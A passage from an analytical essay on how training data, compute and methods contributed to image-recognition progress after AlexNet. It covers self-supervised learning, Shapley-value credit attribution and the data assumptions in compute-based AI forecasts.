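The gain fell from 20 points to four or fewer partly because the later networks had far fewer errors left to remove. Measured as the share of errors removed, the best result beyond the contest images is 21%, a little under half of the 46% in the first row. That is still a large decline, and it continues in the last row.

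The kind of data also changes between the rows. The first tenfold increase added photographs from exactly the categories in the test, with checked labels. JFT and Instagram images had noisier labels, and many showed things outside the test categories. Of the bigger datasets, the full ImageNet, with human-checked labels, gave the largest gain, which suggests label quality and relevance explain some of the difference.

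The test itself was also running out of room. Kolesnikov and colleagues asked people to judge the mistakes of their best network, and in only 19% of cases did they clearly prefer ImageNet's label to the network's answer. Many of the rest were photographs with several objects or with wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues found a similar limit when they fitted a curve to their results:

$$E = a(C + d)^{-b} + c$$

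Here E is the error, C is training compute, and a, b, c and d are constants chosen to fit the results. The constant d is included because even a tiny network gets some answers right. The constant c is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used to train the network, which the simple two-term formula leaves out. As the error approaches c, adding data or compute appears to reduce the error less.

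The benefit of large datasets is clearer on tasks with few labels. After pretraining on JFT-300M, Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network reached 84.1% accuracy with only 100 labeled images per ImageNet category. The same network reached 81.3% when trained on the whole contest set without JFT-300M. Pretraining on a large, noisy dataset more than made up for having 92% fewer carefully checked labels.

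Pretraining on the full ImageNet instead of the contest images also raised accuracy on a dataset of flower species from 89.9% to 99.3%, but accuracy on a dataset of cat and dog breeds rose only from 94.0% to 94.5%. The contest images already included many dog breeds, so the network had less left to learn about pets.

### Images with captions

More recent datasets pair images with captions from the web. A network trained on them learns to match captions to images, so nobody has to choose a list of categories in advance. Captions have many of the same faults as hashtags and often describe things the picture doesn't show, but they can refer to anything people write about.

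By 2021, networks trained on captions came close to the best results from category labels. Zhai and colleagues list 88.6% on ImageNet for ALIGN, which was trained on captions, and 90.45% for their own largest network, trained on JFT-3B. On ObjectNet, a test that shows everyday objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, CLIP, also trained on captions, scored 72.3% and their network scored 70.5%. They suggest that CLIP benefited from not being fine-tuned on ImageNet, whose photographs are more conventional.

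In 2025, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues extended this kind of training to 100 billion pairs of images and text, about 80,000 times the number of images in the ImageNet contest. They report in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that results had largely stopped improving at that scale on many common benchmarks, which mostly reflect Western photographs and habits. Results improved more on tests of cultural diversity and in languages with little text online, because the largest dataset contained more examples of things that are rare on the web. Filtering the images for quality, which usually raises benchmark scores, could remove some of that diversity.

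## Could unlabeled images and more compute have replaced the labels?

Unlabeled images and more compute could replace almost all of the labels by 2020, but not in 2012. In 2020, a network that learned from unlabeled photographs matched AlexNet with a hundredth of the labels but about 2,000 times the training compute. Earlier attempts without checked labels did much worse on ImageNet.

### Google's ten million video frames

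In the best-known attempt from AlexNet's time, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network without labels on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). The network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a set of features and then tries to rebuild the image from them. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding and penalised the network for using many groups of features at once.

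The network had nine layers in three identical stages. Each stage detected patterns in small regions, pooled neighbouring results to reduce the effect of small shifts, and evened out local contrast. Unlike a convolutional network, it learned separate pattern detectors for every position in the image, which gave it a billion weights, about 17 times as many as AlexNet.

One of the network's units responded to faces. Used alone as a face detector, it classified 81.7% of test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When Le and colleagues removed the frames with faces and trained again, the best unit reached only 72.5%. But they had found the face unit by checking the network's units against labeled pictures, so even this result needed some labels.

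For ImageNet, the researchers pretrained the network on unlabeled YouTube and ImageNet images, then adjusted all its weights using ImageNet's labels. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

| ImageNet version | Best earlier method | Same network, labels only | With unlabeled pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 categories, about 9 million images | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| 22,000 categories, about 14 million images | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

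The network trained on half of each collection, so it had about 4.5 or 7 million labels, depending on the collection. That was several times as many as AlexNet had in the contest. Pretraining added two or three points of accuracy but did not replace those labels.

AlexNet's developers reached 32.6% on the 10,000-category version. Unlabeled images may still have helped Le and colleagues' network, which scored only 16.1% when it learned from labels alone. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in network design and training. The two teams also divided the images into training and test sets differently.

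The experiment ran for three days on 16,000 processor cores, or 131 core-years, which was much more hardware than AlexNet used. AlexNet's training would have taken 4.6 core-years by the earlier estimate for a 2006 processor, so the cluster could have done about 28 times as much computation. Training the network probably used much less of that capacity. Each weight applies to only one position, so a pass through all the frames takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, an eighth of AlexNet's total, and using the cluster's full capacity would have required more than 200 passes. Many of the cores were reading data or sending it to other machines.

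### Captions instead of checked labels

Weak labels worked better. In *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) trained a network of AlexNet's design to predict the words in each photograph's title, hashtags and caption. They used 99.2 million Flickr photographs, about 80 times as many as in the ImageNet contest. They removed the 500 most common words, such as "the", and in the main version used the next 1,000. They also chose training examples so that every word came up equally often, which kept a few frequent words from dominating.

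To compare the features with ImageNet's, they kept each network's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output for several tasks. The PASCAL figures are average precision, and the others are accuracy.

| Task | Features from ImageNet labels | Features from Flickr captions |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| SUN scenes | 41.4% | 42.7% |
| Human actions | 51.3% | 51.7% |
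| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Flower species | 80.3% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet contest categories | 53.6% | 34.9% |

Training on captions worked about as well as training on checked labels for scenes, actions and everyday objects, but much worse for flower species and for ImageNet itself. Few people name the exact species or dog breed in a caption, and the ImageNet-trained network had an advantage on the ImageNet test because it had learned from the same categories.

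The caption features would also have lost the 2010 contest. Even with a final classifier trained on all of ImageNet's labels, they reached 34.9% accuracy, while Fisher vectors had reached 54.3% on the 2010 images. The test was somewhat harsh, since Joulin and colleagues used one crop per image and did not fine-tune the network. Under the same conditions, the ImageNet features scored 53.6%, about nine points below AlexNet's published result. Adding nine points to the caption features' score would still leave it below that of Fisher vectors.

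A better network did not solve the problem. GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner, was ten points more accurate than AlexNet on indoor scenes when both were trained on ImageNet's labels, but only two points more accurate when both were trained on captions. Joulin and colleagues suspected GoogLeNet was too small to learn from such varied data. They also found that good features required tens of millions of captioned photographs. Training took up to two weeks on four GPUs, about five times the GPU-days of AlexNet's original training, and the GPUs were probably faster.

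### How contrastive learning works

Self-supervised learning replaces labels with a task that the program can set and mark by itself. In SimCLR, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, the task is to match two altered copies of the same photograph. This is a form of contrastive learning, because the network also has to tell those copies apart from copies of other photographs. Each training step works as follows:

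1. The program draws a batch of N photographs, typically 4,096, and makes two copies of each. It crops every copy at random, distorts its colours and sometimes blurs it.
2. A ResNet turns each copy into a list of 2,048 numbers (more in wider versions), and a small extra network shortens the list to 128.
3. The program measures how similar each pair of short lists is. The similarity s is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
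4. For each copy i and its partner j, it calculates the loss below, a penalty that training tries to reduce.
5. It adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss.

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

The sum covers all the other copies in the batch, including the partner. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the most similar copies count. Suppose a batch has only two photographs, of a dog and a boat, and τ is 0.5. If one dog copy has a similarity of 0.8 to the other dog copy and 0.2 and 0.1 to the boat copies, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. If training raises the similarity between the dog copies to 0.9 and lowers the other two to zero, the loss falls to 0.29.

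After training, the researchers discard the small extra network. They then train a classifier on the longer lists or fine-tune the whole network with whatever labels they have.

This procedure gives the network no signal that two different beagles belong together. If both are in the same batch, the loss even pushes their representations apart. But to match altered copies of an image, the network has to rely on features that survive cropping and recolouring, such as the shape of an ear, and other beagles share those features.

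The choice of alterations therefore matters a lot. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion the network can match them by colour and learn little else. Assran, Caron and colleagues (2022) tested this with a related method in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning*. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, accuracy was 7% when the two copies had the same colours and more than 48% when the colours differed. People still supply knowledge about images in these methods by deciding which changes leave an object's category the same.

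### How few labels were enough

Chen and colleagues pretrained their networks on the ImageNet contest images without using the labels, then fine-tuned them with 1% or 10% of the labels. With 1%, ResNet-50 reached 48.3% top-1 accuracy, compared with 25.4% without pretraining. With 10%, it reached 65.6%, compared with 56.4%.

Larger networks gained more. A ResNet-50 four times as wide, with 375 million weights, reached 63.0% top-1 accuracy with 1% of the labels and 74.4% with 10%. AlexNet had reached 62.5% on the 2010 contest images with all the labels. The two can be compared on the 2012 images by top-5 accuracy. The wide network scored 85.8% with 1% of the labels, while five AlexNets with their predictions averaged had scored 83.6% with all of them.

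*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) describes SimCLRv2, a successor to SimCLR that uses bigger networks and adds a step. After pretraining and fine-tuning, the large network classifies the unlabeled images, and another network learns from those classifications. According to Assran and colleagues, SimCLRv2's largest network, with 795 million weights, reached 74.9% accuracy with 1% of the labels, and the added step raised the best result to 76.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 needs all 1.28 million labels to do as well.

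Assran and colleagues' own method needed even fewer labels. It hides most of one copy of an image and trains a vision transformer to put that copy into the same cluster as the complete one. An extra term in the loss makes the network spread images over all the clusters, because it could otherwise succeed by putting every image into one.

| Method | Labels per category | Labels in total | Top-1 accuracy |
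|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues' largest network | 1 | 1,000 | 57.1% |
| Assran and colleagues' largest network | 2 | 2,000 | 66.4% |
| Assran and colleagues' largest network | 5 | 5,000 | 72.1% |
| Fisher vectors | about 1,200 | 1.2 million | 54.3% |
| AlexNet | about 1,200 | 1.2 million | 62.5% |

This network did better with one labeled image per category than Fisher vectors had with 1.2 million labels. With two per category, or 0.16% of the contest's labels, it outperformed AlexNet. *MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) later set a record for classification with few labels among networks pretrained only on the contest images, so one label per category may now be enough to outperform AlexNet.

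Autoencoders reduced the need for labels far less, even with the networks of 2021. Assran and colleagues also tested masked autoencoders, which hide parts of an image and learn to rebuild the missing pixels. With five labels per category, the best of them reached 42.3% accuracy. But when fine-tuned on all of ImageNet's labels, a masked autoencoder was as accurate as a network of the same size trained with their own method. Rebuilding images seems to prepare a network well for learning from many labels, but not from few. Google's experiment had also relied on rebuilding images, so more compute alone probably would not have let it replace ImageNet's labels.

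### What the saved labels cost in compute

Counting operations, as OpenAI did for AlexNet, gives an estimate of SimCLR's training compute. Training ResNet-50 takes about 24 billion operations per image. SimCLR makes 1,000 passes through the 1.28 million images and processes two copies of each image per pass, for a total of about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, 130 times AlexNet's training compute. The wide version, which matched AlexNet using 1% of the labels, has nearly 16 times as many weights as the standard ResNet-50 and needs about 16 times as many operations, or roughly 2,000 times AlexNet's compute.

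Assran and colleagues' largest network needed fewer labels and used a broadly similar amount of compute. It is a transformer, which uses each weight about once for every patch of an image. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, processing just the two main copies of each image during training would take about 640 times AlexNet's compute. The method also processes ten small crops of each image, which probably raises the total to a few thousand times AlexNet's compute.

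These ratios compare networks of very different designs, but Chen and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 allow a comparison within a single design. Ordinary training makes about 90 passes with one copy of each image, so SimCLR's 1,000 passes with two copies take about 22 times as much compute. The next table gives estimates of how many labels the same network would have needed without pretraining, made by drawing straight lines between its results on a logarithmic scale.

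| Labels used with SimCLR | Accuracy | Labels needed without pretraining | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 (1%) | 48.3% | about 70,000 | 5.5 times |
| 128,000 (10%) | 65.6% | about 370,000 | 2.9 times |
| 1.28 million (all) | 76.0% | about 1.2 million | none |

The same amount of extra compute replaced fewer labels as labels became more plentiful, until it no longer helped. Pretraining still helped the wide network even with all the labels, raising its accuracy from 78.4% to 80.4%, so when compute stops replacing labels depends on the size of the network.

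Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021), in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, argued that human labels remained indispensable and that self-supervised learning worked best alongside them. Most of them worked at Scale AI, which sells data labeling, so they had a commercial interest in that conclusion. They accepted, however, that self-supervised learning could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Some labels do remain necessary, because a network can learn to group beagles together by itself but someone has to tell it that the group is called "beagle". That takes only a few labels per category, though, and ImageNet had over a thousand for each.

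### Learning from unselected photographs

SimCLR saved less human work than its results suggest. It trained on ImageNet's own images without their labels, but people had already checked that each image showed an object from one of the 1,000 categories, so the training set still depended on human selection.

In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild*, Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 1.3 billion weights on a billion random photographs, using 512 GPUs. It reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and 77.9% with 10% of ImageNet's images. Self-supervised learning evidently did not depend on ImageNet's careful selection, at least with this much data and compute.

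Selecting images still helps, but programs can now do much of it. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion Instagram images. They used an earlier self-supervised network to group the images by content, then sampled evenly from the groups to get 1.689 billion. They also added images similar to those in existing datasets, and the images from some of those datasets, including ImageNet.

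In shorter test runs, a network trained on this mixture reached 87.2% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the raw Instagram images. Both scores came from training a simple classifier with ImageNet's labels on top of the fixed network. The gap was much larger for plant and animal species, 87.0% against 70.1%, probably because random photographs contain too few examples of most species.

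Siméoni and colleagues report that self-supervised networks have now caught up with networks trained on labels or captions, whose ImageNet accuracy had largely stopped rising. Their main DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion weights and processed 3.7 million image patches per step for a million training steps. At six operations per weight per patch, its training took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute.

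### Could a laboratory have done this in 2012?

The wide SimCLR network would have taken about 30 years to train on AlexNet's two graphics cards. A hundred such cards could have done it in seven months, for about $50,000, if they had worked together perfectly. Memory would have been another obstacle, because each card had 3 GB and training needs about 4.5 GB just to store the network's weights and their corrections.

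By comparison, checking the contest's images would have cost about $4,200 at the low rate assumed earlier. Even at ten times that rate, the labels would have been cheaper than the cards, so replacing labels with compute would have made little sense for a university group. Google could have done it, with one training run taking about seven months on its 16,000 cores at the speed assumed earlier.

But Google would also have needed to know the method. Chen and colleagues trace the principle of making a network's descriptions agree across altered versions of an image to 1992, and they say that nearly all the parts of SimCLR had appeared in earlier work. They added the combination, which they found by training many networks with different alterations and settings and testing how well a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels could use each network's features. Without a large labeled collection,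 they would have had a much harder time telling which alterations worked.

Without ImageNet, researchers might have worked harder on unlabeled images and found a method for training on them sooner. They would still have had to wait for cheaper compute, and a network trained this way would probably have matched AlexNet closer to 2020 than to 2012.

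## How can the credit be divided between data, compute and method?

Different ways of dividing the credit give very different answers, because the benefit of added images depends on the method and compute used with them. Larger datasets account for about a tenth of the progress after AlexNet, according to the best-known estimate. For the earlier switch from Fisher vectors to AlexNet, data's share of the credit on one benchmark is 25%, 75% or 125%, depending on the rule used to divide it.

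### An equation fitted to published networks

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) made the estimate for progress after AlexNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They extended Thompson and colleagues' collection of networks tested on ImageNet, recording each network's top-1 accuracy, publication year, training compute and number of training images. They took at most three networks from any paper and left out later re-implementations, which can benefit from newer software. Then they fitted this equation:

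$$P = \sigma(C)\times\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.154\,\ln(\text{compute})$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year}-2012) + 0.063\,\ln(\text{images})$$

P is the predicted top-1 accuracy. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, rising fastest in the middle and flattening at both ends. Compute and images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. C and D are scores here, unlike in the two-term error formula, where they were the amounts themselves.

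Because the equation multiplies the compute term by the data term, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. When both terms are close to 1, the equation is nearly the same as the two-term formula, except that A and B shrink every year.

The equation represents better methods through that yearly shrinking. If a 2019 network is more accurate than a 2012 network would have been with the same compute and images, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They found no clear evidence that better methods also let networks learn more from the same number of images. They estimate that gain at 38% a year, but the interval runs from −47% to 134%.

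### Averaging over every order

The equation is curved, so the contribution of each input depends on which inputs have already changed. Take a hypothetical network from 2019 with 1,000 times AlexNet's compute and 100 times as many training images. Its predicted accuracy is 86.1%, 25.4 points above the equation's figure for AlexNet. Compute adds 14.3 of those points if it changes first, but only 6.7 if it changes after the year and the number of images.

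Erdil and Besiroglu handle this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. An input's share is the average gain from changing it, taken over all six orders in which the three inputs can change. On average, compute adds 10.6 points to the hypothetical network, or 42% of the gain. The year accounts for 48% and data for 10%.

The next table gives some of the shares they calculated for real networks. BiT-L is Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network, and ViT-e is a very large vision transformer.

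| Comparison | Gain in accuracy (points) | Better methods | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no increase |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 24.2 | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 10.4 | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 10.0 | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, attributes roughly 45% of the gains to compute, 45% to better methods and 10% to data. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points hardly changes the shares.

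Data's share of the gain nearly doubles when BiT-L is compared with ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet, although its contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.3 points. The share rises because the total gain is less than half as large. A statement such as "data accounts for 22% of progress" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the two networks being compared.

A Shapley value gives credit only to inputs that changed. AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same contest images, so data receives no credit for the 23.7-point difference between them. Data would also receive no credit for AlexNet's lead over Fisher vectors on the 2010 contest images.

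### The equation at AlexNet's starting point

For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are all zero, which leaves C = 0.889 and D = 1.783. Since e^−0.889 is 0.411, the compute term is 1/1.411, or 0.709. The data term is likewise 0.856, and their product is 0.607. AlexNet's published accuracy on the 2010 images was 62.5%, so the fit is good at this point.

| Change from AlexNet | Compute term | Data term | Predicted accuracy |
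|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.856 | 60.7% |
| Ten times the compute | 0.776 | 0.856 | 66.4% |
| Ten times the images | 0.709 | 0.873 | 61.9% |
| A tenth of the images | 0.709 | 0.837 | 59.3% |

According to the equation, ten times the compute adds about 6 points of accuracy and ten times the images about 1, so compute was the main constraint on AlexNet unless images were several times cheaper to obtain. Accuracy would still be capped if only one input grew, at 70.9% with unlimited images and AlexNet's compute, and at 85.6% with unlimited compute and AlexNet's images.

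Ceilings like these also make compute multipliers depend on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months. For 88%, the halving time is less than a month, because early methods could hardly reach that level with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which may be one reason their estimated halving time is longer, at 16 months.

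The equation greatly underestimates the loss from using a tenth of the images. It predicts a loss of 1.3 points, but ResNet-50 lost about 20 points in Chen and colleagues' baseline with only 10% of the labels.

AlexNet's design also lost far more accuracy than the equation predicts when it was trained on fewer images. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained nearly the same network on reduced versions of the contest's training set. They trained every network for the same number of steps, so compute stayed fixed while the number of images changed.

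| Maximum images per category | Measured accuracy | Measured loss (points) | Loss predicted by the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 (full set) | 55.2% | – | – |
| 500 | 47.6% | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 38.4% | 16.7 | 0.9 |

With 100 images per category, accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing. That collapse reflects the training settings more than the shortage of labels. *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation* (2016) reports that an AlexNet trained from scratch on 40 images per category reached a top-5 accuracy of 28.8%, when guessing would give 0.5%. Even compared with this result, the equation's prediction is far too high. For AlexNet's compute and 40,000 images, it predicts a top-1 accuracy of 59%, about twice the measured top-5 accuracy, and top-1 accuracy can never exceed top-5.

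Yosinski and colleagues concluded that much more data would probably not help the design significantly, because accuracy rose by only 1.1 points between 1,000 and 1,300 images per category. But that step added only 30% more images. On a logarithmic scale, the gain corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase in data, still several times the equation's estimate. The rate was falling quickly, however, so the next tenfold increase would probably have added less than 9 points.

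### Why the equation fails for smaller datasets

The collection starts with AlexNet, and networks built to do well on ImageNet rarely train on less than the full contest set. The data coefficient therefore mostly describes what happened when researchers went from 1.28 million images to hundreds of millions. The equation is reasonable in that range, since its 1.2 points per tenfold increase in images lies within the 0.5 to 4 points that the experiments with larger datasets showed.

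The data coefficient would have to be about 0.65, ten times its fitted value, for the equation to predict a 20-point loss from removing nine tenths of AlexNet's images. Statistical uncertainty cannot explain that difference, since even at 0.089, the top of the published interval, the predicted loss is only 1.9 points. No single coefficient would fit both ranges, because the benefit of more images falls off much faster than the equation allows.

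The data coefficients also depend on the priors Erdil and Besiroglu used, which are starting assumptions about the likely size of each coefficient. These priors pull the estimates towards zero. Without them, resampling the collection produced unrealistic data coefficients about 5% of the time, because too few networks had trained on unusually large datasets to estimate the coefficients reliably. The priors were fairly broad, so they probably matter less than the missing small datasets. But data's share of the credit is still the least certain part of the result, because the collection contains so little information about it.

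Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the equation far outside the range of their collection. For example, it predicts an implausible 50% accuracy for a model trained with AlexNet's compute on a single image.

The equation therefore cannot be used to divide the credit for the 2012 shift. In the equation, methods improve at a steady rate from year to year, so it also cannot represent a sudden change of method. The network and the Fisher-vector runner-up both competed in 2012 and used the same images, so the equation could explain the gap between them only through compute or random error.

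### Two methods, each with few and many images

Dividing the credit for 2012 requires results for each method with both a small and a large dataset. All four results exist for PASCAL VOC 2007, though they come from separate experiments. The official collection has 5,011 training images and 4,952 test images, according to *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015).

*Improving the Fisher kernel for large scale image classification* (Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink, 2010) reports an average precision of 58.3% for Fisher-vector classifiers that used only edge descriptors and the official images. Sánchez and colleagues then trained other classifiers on up to 350,000 photographs from Flickr groups. Combining the scores of the two sets of classifiers gave an average precision of 63.3%.

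For AlexNet, *Context Encoders* (2016) lists 53.3% when training started from random weights and 78.2% when the network first trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Method | Official images only | With a large labeled set added | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 58.3% | 63.3% | 5.0 |
| AlexNet | 53.3% | 78.2% | 24.9 |
| AlexNet's lead (points) | −5.0 | 14.9 | 19.9 |

The interaction effect is 19.9 points, which turns AlexNet's 5-point deficit on the small dataset into a 15-point lead on the large one. Going from Fisher vectors with few images to AlexNet with many also adds 19.9 points. The two figures are equal only because AlexNet's deficit on the small dataset happens to be the same size as the Fisher vectors' gain from more images.

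The next table divides those 19.9 points in three ways.

| Rule | Credit to data | Credit to method |
|---|---|---|
| Add images first, then change method | 5.0 points (25%) | 14.9 points (75%) |
| Change method first, then add images | 24.9 points (125%) | −5.0 points (−25%) |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 14.95 points (75%) | 4.95 points (25%) |

The added images' share of the credit can exceed 100% because switching to AlexNet with only the official images would have lowered accuracy. The added images made up that loss and also produced the whole improvement.

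The total gain can be written as m + d + i, where m is the effect of changing the method on the small dataset (−5.0), d is the effect of more images on the old method (5.0), and i is the interaction (19.9). Every rule credits m to the method and d to data. The interaction goes to the method if the images come first, to data if the method comes first, and half to each under the Shapley rule. The four results give no reason to prefer one of these rules. The choice would hardly matter if i were small compared with the total, but here i is as large as the total.

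### How far to trust the four results

ImageNet had more than three times as many images as the Flickr set, and its labels were cleaner. Results with long Fisher vectors improved by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in images. At that rate, expanding the Flickr set to match ImageNet's 1.2 million images would have added about 2 points. This would raise data's Shapley share from 75% to 80%, so the difference in size is not a serious problem here. The difference in label quality is harder to correct for.

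Sánchez and colleagues later tuned the Fisher-vector method, by sampling patches more densely among other changes, and raised its score from 58.3% to 61.8% with the official images alone. This gain was more than two thirds of what the Flickr photographs had added.

The result for AlexNet with few images is also low compared with other networks. A network based on VGG-16, a 16-layer design from 2014, scored 67.1% from random weights, according to *Learning Deep Representations Using Convolutional Auto-encoders with Symmetric Skip Connections* (2016). Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 did about as well, with 67.3% from scratch and 85.0% after pretraining. Using the ResNet-50 figures instead of AlexNet's gives these shares:

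| Network compared with Fisher vectors | Interaction (points) | Data's share if images come first | Data's share if method comes first | Data's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.9 | 25% | 125% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.7 | 19% | 66% | 43% |

The Shapley rule gives data less than half the credit when the newer network is ResNet-50, even though the photographs and the older method are unchanged. The AlexNet row is the relevant one for the 2012 shift because ResNet-50 did not exist yet.

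Compute changed along with the images. *Context Encoders* reports that pretraining on ImageNet took three days, so the 24.9 points include the effect of a much longer training run. To separate compute from data, researchers would have to test each method on each set of images at two levels of compute, which makes eight results instead of four. Training AlexNet longer on the 5,011 official images alone would probably have helped little, since it overfitted badly on small collections. If so, the eight results would show another large interaction, between images and compute, and the credit would again depend on the splitting rule.

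A proper experiment would draw all its training sets from one collection, for example 12,800, 128,000 and 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. It would tune both methods separately at each size and repeat every run with different random samples. It would also test Fisher vectors of several lengths, because longer vectors gained more from added photographs in Sánchez and Perronnin's Flickr experiment.

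### The same problem in language models

Research on language models has also moved from fitted equations to direct experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the Shapley method to 231 models that predict the next piece of a text. It attributes 49% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models, 32% to more text, 17% to more efficient use of data and 2% to more efficient use of model weights.

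More text therefore gets a much larger share of the credit than more images did. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because the language study splits compute into model size and amount of text. Training on more text takes more compute, but that study credits the benefit to data.

Ho and colleagues also point out that they cannot tell whether data efficiency improved because methods learned more from the same text or because the text was better. New methods and larger models often appeared together, which makes their effects hard to separate in published results.

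In 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show run by Dwarkesh Patel, published an experiment that separates the effect of text from that of method by training a model on every combination of seven recipes and seven public text collections. A recipe includes the network's design and the procedure for adjusting its weights. The recipes range from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and the text collections come from the same years. The experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

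Newer text had a compute multiplier of 12.0 and newer recipes had one of 3.7, both at a training budget of 10^19 FLOP.

To look for interactions, the experimenters compared all 49 combinations at about a third of that budget. They predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the text, which explained 88% of the variance. The remaining 12% includes random noise as well as interactions, since each combination had only one training run. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

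The 88% is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because the percentage can be high even when an interaction matters. The same calculation for Fisher vectors and AlexNet on VOC 2007 gives 71%, although the interaction there determines which method wins. The language result is still the stronger of the two, since a simple sum fits four results more easily than it fits 49.

The multipliers give another reason for doubt. If the gains from text and recipes were independent and scores rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, using both should cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). The experimenters measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. The gains from newer recipes and newer text may therefore partly overlap. Scores may also not rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, in which case the two multipliers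 can't simply be multiplied together.

Most of the newer collections in this experiment are better-filtered selections from the same archive of web pages, so the 12.0 mainly measures the effect of data quality. The image comparison above instead mainly measures the effect of having many more labeled examples.

The largest training budget was about 21 times AlexNet's, far below that of current language models. The experimenters expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also think newer recipes may have helped mainly by preventing failures that occur only in very large training runs, which made those runs possible. A comparison at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure that benefit, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could be very different, or even reversed, for the largest models.

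## What do forecasts based on compute alone miss?

A forecaster in 2006 who knew exactly how much compute AlexNet would need could have predicted its success for 2007, five years too early. A forecaster who estimated the requirement from Fisher vectors would have predicted a date at least eight years too late. The best-known forecasts of advanced AI also start from a compute requirement, and they usually include the compute needed to process training data but not the time needed to obtain that data.

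### How data enters the forecasts

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main estimates use this formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of weights, and KP^α is the number of samples, each one horizon long. Data enters only as a multiplier, because twice as many samples take twice as much compute.

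Cotra applies the formula to a network that could learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 10^11 operations per subjective second, 3 billion weights, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. This gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she prices at $200 million. (The formula as printed has 10^11 in place of P, but her total requires 3 billion.) Training would take 65 billion samples of one hour each, or 7.4 million years of play. The $200 million pays for running the network through all that play, but not for making enough different games. Cotra explicitly assumes that training data was not a bottleneck, and attributes the lack of such a network in 2020 to models that were too small and horizons that were too short.

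Cotra's transformative model has about 3 × 10^14 weights. With the same K and α, it would need about 650 trillion training samples. If each sample lasted one second, they would add up to 20 million years of experience, about 7,000 times the experience in GPT-3's training text. If each lasted a year, the total would be 650 trillion years. Cotra considered any sample length from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

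She did consider where the samples might come from. A model could imitate records of human experts, learn from people's ratings of its actions, or compete against copies of itself in simulated worlds. She also warned that training some of the models she described might not be economically or logistically feasible. But the forecast doesn't include a separate date by which the samples must exist. Epoch AI explains that the forecast's date depends on three trends: falling compute prices, growing budgets and more efficient algorithms.

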